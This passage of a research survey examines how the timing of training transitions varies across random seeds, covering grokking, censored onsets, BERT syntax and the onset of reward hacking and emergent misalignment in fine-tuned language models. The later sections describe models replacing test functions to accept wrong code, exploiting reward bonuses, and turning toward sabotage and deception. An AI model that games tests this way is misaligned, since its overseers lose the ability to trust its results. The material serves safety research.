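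The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the exam questions. Zhao and colleagues checked it with Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the closest distribution with a single peak. A single-peaked distribution would produce a gap as large as theirs less than one time in a thousand. The distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 runs had only one peak, so that loss did not reveal the two groups.

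The reinitialized runs share most of their weights, so they may differ less than runs pretrained separately. Partial reinitialization also doesn't show when an ability would have appeared in the original pretraining.

Not every setup produces split results. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained image models to judge whether two objects are the same, with five seeds per configuration. In one configuration, one of the five seeds did much worse than the others on unfamiliar kinds of objects, and in another configuration, two did. The other configurations showed no such split.

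### How a smooth change can look like a jump

Researchers usually train one model at each size and plot the scores against size. If runs fall into two groups, the plot can jump even when nothing changes abruptly with size. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed run 5%, and the share of successful runs is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. The average score then rises evenly, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%.

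A researcher who trains one model per size would most likely see scores of 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, and might conclude that the ability requires a model of at least the third size. With other seeds, the scores could be 5%, 90%, 5% and 90%. Zhao and colleagues found both smooth and abrupt series among their seeds, and the most common score jumped at a size where the share of successful runs was rising only gradually.

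Some changes with size were truly abrupt. In the addition task, highly successful runs first appeared when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most runs didn't succeed until the models were well above these sizes. In the counting task, successful runs improved steadily as the models got wider, but average accuracy fell and then rose because the share of successful runs did the same.

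A jump between two model sizes is a difference between separately trained models, so it doesn't show when either model learned the task. Averaging over seeds can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding jumps that do happen during training. If each run jumps at a different step, the average rises smoothly, so researchers need to measure the onset time of each run separately.

### Runs that settle and runs that swing

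*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) followed individual runs as they learned to turn English statements into questions. The training questions fit both rules described earlier. On the unfamiliar test sentences, a model that always moves the main clause's auxiliary scores 100%, and one that always moves the first auxiliary scores 0%.

Training also included copying statements. Statements with a clause in the middle, such as "the dog that has barked is asleep", favour the main-clause rule. None of 50 seeds learned that rule without them. With a mixture of statements, some seeds learned the main-clause rule, some learned the other, and many swung between high and low scores during training. All the models still scored 100% on familiar sentences.

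Qin and colleagues measured the swings with *total variation*:

TV = (1/|T|) × Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|,

where Acc_t is the accuracy on unfamiliar sentences at checkpoint t, and |T| is the number of checkpoints. It is the average change from one checkpoint to the next, ignoring direction. They saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps for 300,000 steps, or about 150 in all. A run that rises from 0% to 100% once and stays there has a total variation of 100/150, or 0.67 percentage points. A run that moves up or down by 20 points at every checkpoint has a total variation of 20 points.

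A slow rise without reversals also has a total variation of 0.67 points, so a low value shows that a run is steady but not that it had a sharp transition. Measurement noise adds to the total, and a swing that begins and ends between two checkpoints isn't counted.

The steadiest runs ended at either 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture of statements, while less steady runs tended to end in between. Qin and colleagues found two clear groups only after excluding the unstable runs. Zhao and colleagues found two groups among all 80 seeds in a similar experiment that lasted 600,000 steps, twice as long. The extra training may have given more runs time to settle, though the details of the data also differed.

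With the original version of the training data, every run scored 0% on unfamiliar sentences when its training loss levelled off, and some runs began to apply the main-clause rule only later. A researcher who stopped training when the loss levelled off would have concluded that no seed generalizes. Zhao and colleagues trained their addition models until they had mastered sums of the practised lengths, for at most 30,000 steps, so some of their failed runs may have generalized with more training.

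Researchers can choose training data that make a run's transition easier to date. Qin and colleagues trained models on statements that favour the main-clause rule and varied the number of distinct sentence structures. With fewer than five structures, training was steady but the models memorized them. With 5 to 20, the runs swung widely, and with 50 or more, they reliably settled on the main-clause rule.

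### Generalization that a model later loses

A run can also generalize for a long time before it fails. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, continued two standard grokking experiments far beyond their usual length, up to 10 million steps. A network that recognizes handwritten digits did best on new images at about 1 million steps and then got worse, while its accuracy on the training images stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin call this *anti-grokking*. (Researchers use "ungrokking" for a loss of generalization after retraining on a smaller dataset, whereas here the data stayed the same.)

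Accuracy on digits fell to about 50%, well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, although their summary describes the loss as a fall to chance. In a later paper, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), they report that a transformer trained on modular addition averaged 97% accuracy on unseen sums while it generalized and 68% after the decline. A small GPT-2 model showed the same pattern on a task that required combining two facts.

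These test questions resembled the training data, so anti-grokking is not strictly a failure on unfamiliar kinds of input. The main runs used no weight decay, and the digit network lost less accuracy in runs that did. The experiments covered few seeds, so they show that accuracy can fall this way but not how much the timing varies.

*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) reports a modular addition experiment in which accuracy dropped repeatedly after grokking in all five seeds. The experiment used Muon, an optimizer (a method for turning errors into weight changes) that has become common in large-scale training. Each run fell below 95% accuracy at between 137 and 321 checks after grokking, and the lowest accuracy was 16%.

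The collapsed models retained what they had learned. When Janati and colleagues fitted a new output layer to them using only training examples, accuracy on unseen sums returned to between 98% and 100%. Updates to the original output layer had caused the collapse, and small numerical errors in the loss calculation contributed. With a more accurate calculation, none of the five runs collapsed again before step 100,000. The same correction did not prevent collapse in a version of the network with a normalization step.

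### What decides whether a run generalizes

As with the timing of grokking, a comparison between runs is easier to trust if chance events during training decide the outcome than if the cause was already present in the model. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for an earlier cause. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers from different seeds on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each model then learned to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. The training questions used cities from either the Americas or the rest of the world, and the test questions combined the two.

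The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but accuracy on the combined questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 278 models, 216 never exceeded about 20%. The models that failed to generalize did as well on the kind of question they were trained on as the models that generalized, so slow learning alone does not explain the failures.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The fine-tuning seed made little difference, except for models near the boundary between failure and success. McCoy and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning seed and still found large differences, so BERT's pretrained weights may be near that boundary for their task.

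To test the cause, Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate the internal activations of a good one, first on ordinary pretraining text and then during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the combined questions rose to 27% and 28%. When the poor models imitated the good model's outputs instead, accuracy stayed at about 7%. The poor models therefore lacked something internal before fine-tuning began.

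Grouping runs by their initial weights would not remove this difference. Yang and Park combined the initial weights of ten runs with the data orders of the others. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other initial weights. A measurement of the pretrained model would be a better control, but when models were ranked by the best measurement they found, the top tenth included only 7 of the 15 best models.

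They also fine-tuned the *PolyPythias* models to combine two facts about invented people. Across ten seeds, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% in the 160-million-parameter models and from 30% to 54% in the 410-million-parameter models. The seed changed how well a model generalized, but the runs did not divide clearly into successes and failures.

### When to count a run as censored

A run without a transition may be late or unable to change, and *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell which. In one configuration, 11 of 16 seeds grokked, between epochs 28,861 and 37,838, and training stopped 2,161 epochs after the last onset. The onsets were about 900 epochs apart on average, so at that pace two or three more seeds would have grokked before training stopped. Even at that pace, 2,161 epochs would pass without an onset roughly one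 time in ten, so the gap is only weak evidence that the other five runs would never have grokked.

Dropping the unchanged runs makes the average onset look too early, because it counts only runs that changed before training stopped. Suppose one recipe produces onsets spread evenly between steps 10,000 and 70,000, while another always produces them near step 30,000. If training stops at step 40,000, only half the runs of the first recipe have changed, with an average onset of 25,000. The first recipe seems faster than the second, although its true average is 40,000. Recording the unchanged runs as onsets at step 40,000 would also make the average too early.

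The usual remedy is to treat them as censored. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard tool of medical statistics, uses each run for as long as researchers observed it. At every onset, it multiplies the share of runs still unchanged by

1 − (runs that change at this step) / (runs still under observation and unchanged just before it).

Take ten runs with onsets at steps 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. A hardware fault ends one unchanged run at step 3,500, and the other five reach step 6,000 unchanged. The estimated share still unchanged after step 5,000 is

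9/10 × 8/9 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 57%.

The interrupted run counts in the first two fractions and then drops out. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) explains that excluding such a run entirely wastes the information that it had not changed by step 3,500, while counting its interruption as an onset exaggerates how fast the runs change. The estimate assumes that interrupted runs would have gone on like the others. This is usually true when a hardware fault stops a run, but may not be when a run is stopped because its training has become unstable.

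When some runs are censored, the average onset is unknown, but a researcher can estimate the average number of steps a run goes without a transition, up to a fixed limit. In the example, this is about 4,960 of the first 6,000 steps. If no run in a group changes, the average equals the limit. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) warns that a ratio to such a group's average compares against the length of the observation period, not an observed transition time.

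### When a model with two kinds of run is better

Censoring alone leaves open whether an unchanged run would ever change. A *cure model*, named after patients who will never relapse, adds a group that never will. If that group makes up a share p of all runs, then

share unchanged at step t = p + (1 − p) × S(t),

where S(t) is the share of the other runs that have not changed by step t. As training continues, S(t) falls to zero and the curve levels off at p.

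To estimate p, researchers have to continue training well past the last onset. In the experiment with 16 seeds, five runs (31%) were unchanged at the end. The true p could be 31%, if those five would never have grokked, or zero, if all five were late. A cure model's estimate of p from such data would depend mostly on the assumed shape of S(t).

Sometimes there is a visible reason why an event cannot happen. *PhAIL* (2026), a robotics benchmark, assigns an infinite completion time when an item falls outside the robot's workspace, but treats an attempt that runs out of time as censored. Neural networks rarely show such a clear sign. Every run of Qin and colleagues that later generalized to unfamiliar sentences had first scored 0% on them, so a long, steady score of 0% only suggests that a run will never generalize.

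The learning rate schedule can determine how to model a run that never generalizes. In the grammar experiments, the learning rate fell steadily during training, so the weights were hardly moving by the end. A run that finishes such a schedule without generalizing has failed under that recipe, because training it further would require a new schedule, which makes it a different recipe. A cure model suits these runs, while censoring suits runs that stopped partway or had a constant learning rate.

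Researchers can also choose a recipe under which every run changes. Ootani trained five seeds on a sum of two products modulo 10. None grokked when trained on 10% of the possible problems, three did with 20%, and all five did with 40%. Training on 40% leaves no unchanged runs to classify, but it may also bring the onsets closer together.

Runs that never change can serve as comparisons at every step when researchers estimate how a transition affects behaviour, so they help measure effects that build up slowly. But these runs may have been unusual from the start, like the poor models in Yang and Park's experiment. It is therefore safer to compare runs that change early with runs that change late first, then add the unchanged runs and see whether the estimate moves. An estimate that excludes the unchanged runs applies only to runs that eventually generalize.

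### Dating a run that changes back

A run whose accuracy swings has no single onset time. Suppose its accuracy rises above 50% at step 40,000, falls below 50% at step 60,000 and rises above it for good at step 90,000. The first crossing gives an onset of 40,000 and the last gives 90,000. The last crossing is a poor choice because it depends on when training stops. If training had stopped at step 50,000, the last crossing would have been at step 40,000.

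Requiring several good scores in a row prevents one lucky score from counting as an onset, but it doesn't guarantee that the ability will last. Janati and colleagues required five consecutive checks at 95% or more. All five Muon runs met this rule within 100 steps of one another, and all later collapsed repeatedly. Ootani counts a run as grokked if its best score ever reaches 70%, so a run that later lost the ability would also count.

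Staggered adoption assumes that a transition lasts, so in runs that change back, the onset can only mark when the ability first appeared. Researchers can instead record at every checkpoint whether the ability is present and compare the periods with and without it. How they should measure presence depends on the suspected mechanism. The collapsed Muon models still contained the information needed for the right answer, so an effect of that information could continue after the collapse, while an effect of answering correctly would stop.

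Excluding the unstable runs would select runs by what happened after their first transition, although it would make transitions easier to date. It would also discard useful evidence. If misconduct rises whenever a run gains the ability and falls whenever it loses it, steady drift from longer training cannot explain the pattern. A disturbance in the weights could still change both at once, and an effect that outlasts the ability would make the periods without it look too much like the periods with it.

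## Reward hacking and emergent misalignment: onset times in fine-tuning

When developers train a finished language model further, it can start reward hacking, which means cheating to earn a reward. It can also develop *emergent misalignment*, which is broad bad behaviour after training on something narrow. These changes bear more directly on safety than grokking and induction heads, which are convenient to study but don't make a model dangerous.

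Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The rate of malicious answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

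If hacking causes the wider misconduct that Jose and Stastny found, runs that begin to hack early should also begin to misbehave early.

### When half the answers are hacks

The best data on timing come from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters trained on programming problems. It covers 325 completed reinforcement learning runs with 33 recipes, which differ in model size, problem order, learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem.

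In 305 of the runs, the model could replace the function that tests its code with its own version that accepted wrong solutions. In the other 20, it could memorize the answers to the example tests in the problem statement. An answer earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed either the real tests or the flawed ones.

Deng and colleagues define the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. A typical step samples 16 answers to each of 16 problems, and the problems change from step to step. If a run's true hacking rate is 40%, the measured rate varies by chance by about 3 percentage points when answers are independent, but by about 12 when the answers to each problem tend to be either all hacks or all non-hacks. A single unusual batch could therefore make the onset appear too early.

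Runs that never reach the threshold get the last training step as their onset. This does not affect the median onset if more than half of the runs reach the threshold.

Repeated runs of the same recipe begin to hack at different times. Deng and colleagues plot these times without giving standard deviations, but we can estimate them roughly from how much the median onset differs between random halves of a recipe's ten runs. If onset times are normally distributed, the two medians differ on average by about 0.6 standard deviations.

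| Recipe for the 4-billion-parameter model | Estimated CV of onset time | Simulator's error in the median onset |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | no spread | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 30% | 13% |
| Random order, second version | 45% | 14% |
| Problems most often hacked first | 45% | 8% |
| Problems most often hacked last | 75% | 18% |
| Easy problems first | 15% | 10% |
| 32 answers per problem | 65% | 19% |
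| 64 answers per problem | 35% | 8% |

With the lower learning rate, all ten runs have the same recorded onset, most likely because none of them reached the threshold. The middle value for the other seven recipes is 45%, compared with 12% to 25% in the better-measured grokking experiments. The highest figures are probably too high, because each difference is expressed as a percentage of a median, which is sometimes low by chance. With ten runs per recipe, some of the variation between rows is also due to chance.

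A model that hacks more often before training does not necessarily reach the threshold sooner, and Deng and colleagues found cases where it took much longer. The onset also depends on the training recipe. For example, sampling more answers per problem can make the onset earlier. Within a recipe, however, all runs of a given model size start from the same model, so their initial hacking rates are identical and cannot explain why one run hacks before another.

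### Predicting the onset by simulation

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that predicts when hacking will take over without training the model. It tracks the probability of a correct answer, a hack or some other failure for each problem, and works as follows:

1. Estimate the starting probabilities from answers that the model gives before training.
2. Take the problems that the recipe schedules for the next step and draw random outcomes for their answers.
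3. Score each outcome by its reward, minus the average reward for the same problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.
4. Use the scores to adjust the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the batch.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends, and record when hacks first make up half the answers.

In step 4, the simulator works with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. If D is the amount by which training has so far shifted the log-odds of hacking on a problem, the next value is approximately

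D + r × (A × D + b),

where r follows the learning rate, and A and b depend on the scores in the batch. A strengthens or weakens the existing shift, while b lets success on one problem change behaviour on another. Deng and colleagues fitted these effects to ten runs of the smaller model and then simulated each recipe for the larger model 100 times. Because the outcomes in step 2 are random, the simulations produce a distribution of onset times.

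Luck matters partly because of how step 3 scores answers. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem compile but only one passes, by hacking. The average reward is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.73, so the hack scores (3.5 − 0.69) / 0.73, or about 3.9. If seven honest answers had also passed, the hack would have scored 1. A hack that turns up by chance on a hard problem is therefore strongly reinforced, which makes further hacks more likely. Deng and colleagues suggest a related reason why training on easy problems first can make hacking start earlier: it concentrates the hard problems later, where few correct answers compete with the hacks.

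The simulator's predicted median onset differed from the actual median by 11.3% on average across the eight recipes, or 12.9% excluding the recipe with no spread. It also ranked the recipes well, with a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual order. It was less reliable for the runs that began to hack earliest. In three recipes, its estimate of the step by which a fifth of the runs had begun to hack was off by at least 18%.

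The simulator provides useful evidence about whether onset timing is as-if random. Simulated runs of one recipe differ only in the answers they sample, so if they reproduced the full spread of real onset times, sampling luck would be enough to explain that spread. The simulated and real spreads match only approximately, but the match makes it plausible that luck plays a large role.

Even if onset times differ between runs purely by chance, comparing the runs may be unfair because they may learn different hacks. One run might find a hack that openly tampers with the tests, while another finds one that looks like careless programming. The first hack might both spread faster and cause more misalignment. Researchers should therefore record which hacks each run learns as well as when it learns them.

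### Dating a hack that spreads slowly

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with scores from another language model, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a certain irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. They date the onset of reward hacking to the first step at which the smoothed average bonus and the smoothed share of high-scoring answers with the feature are both high enough.

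They repeated the dating with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. On a set of instruction-following tasks, a bonus for certain words gave an onset at step 116, with results ranging from 115 to 161 across the 12 pairs. A bonus for self-praise gave step 478, with a range of only 478 to 492. A bonus for a particular format gave step 301, but some thresholds gave a step as late as 443 because the model was slow to master the format.

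The model was quickest to exploit features that tended to accompany good answers in the first 60 steps. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, while the odds of the favoured words were slightly higher in good answers. This pattern comes from comparing different bonuses, not different seeds, but it suggests measuring in every run how often hacks accompany good answers early in training. If they do so more often in the runs that hack earlier, the timing is partly predictable from early behaviour.

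### Comparing misconduct at the same step

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, provides the main evidence that reward hacking spreads into other misconduct. They told a model about several ways to cheat, through invented documents or in its instructions, and then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to those cheats. As the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned on tests of other behaviour, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. The misalignment did not emerge when they prevented the cheating.

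That control is strong evidence, but it changes the rewards, as did the closed loopholes that Jose and Stastny used. In attempts to repeat the result with open models, the models learned to hack but often showed little broad misalignment.

A timing comparison would use runs with the same rewards and the same number of steps. Suppose a recipe has an average onset at step 100, with a coefficient of variation of 45%. The first and last of ten runs would begin to hack about 140 steps apart, more than half the length of an average run in *SimHack*. The corresponding gap for induction heads in Pythia was 0.3% of the run length. At step 100, about half the runs would be hacking. A researcher could give every run the same misconduct tests and compute a difference-in-differences.

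Hacking spreads gradually, so the choice of threshold matters. Under the rule that Deng and colleagues use, a run where 40% of the answers are hacks counts as not yet having changed. If those hacks already make the model misaligned, the estimated effect of hacking will be too small. It would be safer to compare runs above 50% with runs below, say, 5%, and leave out those in between.

Runs can also learn different amounts in the same number of steps. If all 16 answers to a problem fail and earn the same reward, each scores zero and the model learns almost nothing from that problem. A run that has not found the hack may therefore change less per step than one that has. Late runs would then show too little drift, and some effects of learning in general would be mistaken for effects of hacking. Including problems that the model can often solve without hacking reduces this difference, because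 late runs can learn from them too.

Choosing checkpoints by their quality can also invalidate the comparison. In one set of experiments in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI rewarded o3-mini for incorrect answers. Misalignment grew during training, but later checkpoints also produced more incoherent text, so OpenAI reported the latest checkpoint that stayed under fixed limits on incoherence. That checkpoint may come at a different step in each model. This is reasonable for showing that misalignment occurs, but comparing timing requires scores from the same step, with incoherence reported separately.

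The choice of evaluation matters too. The o3-mini model that learned to tamper with programming tests became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned, so general questions about its values would have missed the effect.

Deng and colleagues plan to release their data, but the data cover only answers and rewards from the programming tasks, so they cannot show whether the models' behavior changed outside those tasks. To find out, a researcher would have to repeat the training, save checkpoints and test them. The two models may also be too small to show much emergent misalignment.

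### The dispute over a sharp transition

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. If the examples contain bad advice, the model is trained on it from the first step and has no hack to discover. The only transition that could be timed is a sudden change in the misalignment itself, and researchers disagree about whether one occurs.

In 2025, Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition. They trained very small add-ons to a language model on narrow sets of bad advice and kept the model's own weights fixed. The smallest add-on has rank 1, so it can change the model's internal signals in only one direction.

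In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) copied this rank-1 setup for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, and also tried a larger add-on of rank 32. They trained each in three phases, on either bad, good, then bad advice or good, bad, then good advice. To find sudden turns, they measured the angle at each step between the lines from the add-on's current position to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine of this angle is −1 if the add-on moved in a straight line and +1 if it reversed.

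In the first phase of bad advice, the measure rose suddenly near step 200, but the spike did not recur in the later phases. Rao and colleagues also found no correlation between the spike and the rate of misaligned answers, and concluded that the spike does not reliably mark the onset of misalignment.

This is weaker evidence against a transition than it seems. The spike comes from the rank-1 add-on, but the misalignment rates that Rao and colleagues cite for comparison come from the rank-32 add-on. The later phases are also not independent of the first, in which the add-on had already learned a direction for bad advice, so that direction may not have had to turn again. Researchers would have to repeat the first phase with new seeds to show whether the spike recurs, and Rao and colleagues report no such repeats.

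Rao and colleagues showed how easily a sudden change can mislead. About 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to realign a misaligned model, and further bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

Other results suggest gradual change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained several models on different kinds of bad advice and insecure code. In most cases, misalignment tracked the logarithm of the training loss, rising as the loss fell. They also tried several learning rate schedules for one model and dataset, and no run was much better aligned than another while reaching a similar or lower loss. If misalignment simply follows how well a model has learned its examples, there may be no separate onset to measure.

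Nadaf looked for the start of the shift towards misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by comparing the log-probabilities the model gives to misaligned and aligned answers. The first update on insecure code pushed the model towards the misaligned answers, slightly more than the same code presented as teaching material did. The size of this push predicted how far the model would shift on different questions, and the relationship was the same at steps 20 and 375.

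The model's first movement on this measure is a poor sign of misconduct, because an update on ordinary chat moved the model in the same direction, slightly more consistently than insecure code did. A researcher who used the measure to date the onset might also place it at the first step in every run, leaving no early and late runs to compare. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version.

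A timing comparison needs a transition that recurs across seeds, so that the onset marks the same event in every run. If the spike near step 200 is an accident, using it as the onset assigns each run a random onset time. The early and late groups would then differ only by chance, and the estimated effect would be near zero even if some other event in training made the models misaligned.

### Two seeds, two sequences of events

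Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report some of the few published onset times for emergent misalignment in more than one seed in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They trained 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, with two seeds each, and compared them with models trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, while three other models did so with one seed.

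The last checkpoint without a significant difference came at step 8 for both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, but at steps 24 and 12 for the two Qwen3-235B runs. These timings depend on the size of the test as well as the model, because a larger test would detect a small difference sooner.

In all five models that showed any effect, the run with the second seed became more misaligned. This could be chance, since all five would favor the same seed one time in 16 if the seed made no difference. But the seed may also have fixed something the models shared, such as the order of the training examples.

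On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last safe checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from training past the point where the task is learned. The delay does not establish this, because misalignment would also appear late if the new skill caused it gradually. When they trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after the models had learned only 39% of the task on average, so overtraining cannot be the general explanation.

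The order of events can differ even between two seeds of the same model. Schreiber and Goldstein also gave the models a test of truthfulness. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B became less truthful after step 12, before it had made any measurable progress on the coding task. With the other, it stayed truthful until step 32, by which time it had learned 93% of the task. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base became less truthful after step 3, with 6% of the task learned, and the other after step 20, with all of it learned.

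Researchers could train one such model with many more seeds and compare when truthfulness falls in each run. A drop a fixed number of steps after each run learns the task would suggest that the new skill causes it, while a drop at about the same step in every run would suggest that the length of training does.

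## Experiments that move the transition on purpose

A seed affects every part of a run, so researchers cannot use it to change the onset time alone. They can instead intervene in training to make a transition happen earlier or later. If they choose at random which runs to delay, and the delay changes nothing else, any later difference in behaviour comes from the timing. In practice, every method of moving a transition also changes something else, but the results are still a useful check on comparisons between seeds. Researchers have both interventions and seed comparisons for grammar in BERT and for grokking, and at first the two seem to conflict.

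### Grammar in BERT

In "the cat chased a grey mouse", the word "grey" depends on "mouse", and "mouse" depends on "chased". During pretraining, some attention heads come to specialize in one such relation, such as the one between an adjective and its noun. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this *syntactic attention structure* and train BERT from three seeds to see when it forms. They score it by taking the best head for each relation and counting how often its strongest attention connects a word to the word it depends on.

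The grammar test was BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "the girls wash themselves" and "the girls wash himself". The model is right on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

In every run, the training loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic structure appeared abruptly at the start of this drop, and grammar scores began to climb soon afterwards. The learning-rate warm-up had ended at step 10,000, so it did not cause the change. The drop also remained when Chen and colleagues plotted the loss against the distance the weights had moved instead of the step count, which rules out a burst of unusually large updates as the cause.

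They dated both changes with the same formula. The onset is the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where f is the score and Δ a fixed number of steps. The first bracket is the gain over the next Δ steps and the second is the gain over the last Δ steps, so the formula finds the point where progress speeds up most. Suppose a score is 10% at step 15,000, 12% at step 20,000, 40% at step 25,000 and 45% at step 30,000, and Δ is 5,000. The formula gives 28 − 2 = 26 at step 20,000 and 5 − 28 = −23 at step 25,000, so the onset is step 20,000. This rule needs no threshold, but some step always has the highest value, so it returns a date even for a run that has no transition.

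To control the structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × (attention between syntactically linked words).

The added term, a regularizer, counts the strongest attention that any head gives in each direction between each pair of linked words. An automatic parser marked these links in the training text. The term penalizes the structure when λ is positive and rewards it when λ is negative.

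| Treatment of the structure | Loss, step 100,000 | Grammar, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | Grammar, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

In models trained under a permanent penalty, neither the structure nor the grammar score showed a clear jump. These models trained for as many steps as the normal ones, so training length alone does not produce the jump in grammar. They still scored well above 50%, so some grammatical ability develops without the structure.

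Chen and colleagues also moved the structure's onset by lifting the penalty at different steps, and the jump in grammar always came after the onset. If grammar required only a certain number of training steps, the jump would have stayed at the same step. This is the study's best evidence that the transition matters separately from the length of training, although they accept that the penalty may act on something closely related to the structure they measured.

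### The effect of a brief penalty

A penalty that lasts only 3,000 steps makes the structure form earlier and more strongly than usual. A longer penalty delays and weakens the jump, and an even longer one prevents it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to competition between two strategies. When BERT cannot attend to syntactic neighbours, it learns to use more distant words, and its loss begins to fall sharply near step 6,000. A little of this learning seems to help the structure form afterwards, but once the alternative strategy is established, the jump never happens. Models did worst when the penalty ended in the middle of the switch to the alternative strategy.

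Lifting the penalty late also leaves a model less time to recover before a test at step 100,000. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison 50,000 steps after lifting each model's penalty and found the same overall pattern. The models whose penalty was lifted later had by then trained for longer in total, so a shortage of training cannot explain why they did worse.

The benefit of the brief penalty is small. Chen and colleagues chose a 3,000-step penalty because it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, so a comparison at that step overstates its benefit, and the advantage had disappeared by step 300,000. More important for studies of timing, the same penalty can advance, delay or prevent a transition depending on how long the penalty lasts. A researcher who uses a penalty to create a delay therefore has to measure the onset in every run.

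### Why the seeds appear to disagree

Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the strength of the structure and the grammar score among the 25 finished MultiBERTs. On its own, this result would suggest that the structure is irrelevant to grammar.

The correlation is weak evidence, however. Chen and colleagues report R² values of −317 for grammar and −2,821 for the loss, but an ordinary squared correlation lies between 0 and 1, so these figures do not show how strong a relationship the study could have missed. With 25 models, even a true correlation of 0.4 would reach statistical significance only about half the time.

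A real effect could easily produce a correlation below 0.4, because all 25 models have the structure and differ only in how much of it they have. Suppose each extra point of structure adds half a point to the grammar score. If the structure scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and everything else that affects the grammar score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation is only 0.24. But a penalty that removes 30 points of structure would lower the grammar score by 15 points, which is large enough to see in three runs.

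The effect may also have a threshold. When Chen and colleagues rewarded models for the structure, the models' grammar improved sharply before the structure had finished growing, and at step 100,000 they were no better at grammar than normal models. If a moderate amount of structure is enough and every finished model has it, further differences in structure would not affect grammar.

Finally, the correlation uses models at the end of training, long after both changes. To test timing, one would check whether runs in which the structure forms early also improve early at grammar. Neither set of runs allows this, because the three seeds that Chen and colleagues trained made the transition at nearly the same step, and the public MultiBERTs checkpoints are too far apart to date it. The comparison across seeds and the penalty experiment therefore test different things, and their results are compatible.

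### Predicting human reading times

People read unexpected words more slowly. A language model's *surprisal* at a word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word. Adding surprisal to a regression improves predictions of how long people look at each word. This improvement grows early in pretraining, then levels off or shrinks, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text. Earlier research had placed the peak at about 2 billion training tokens for Pythia models of every size.

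Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, suspected that the peak in how well models predict human reading times was caused by the formation of syntactic and induction heads rather than by the amount of training text. They trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which changed when the heads formed. For three of the four reading-time datasets, the peak moved with the heads, over three orders of magnitude in the number of tokens. A fixed amount of text therefore cannot explain the peak. But batch size affects how fast a model learns almost everything, so a general change in learning speed could still explain why the peak moved.

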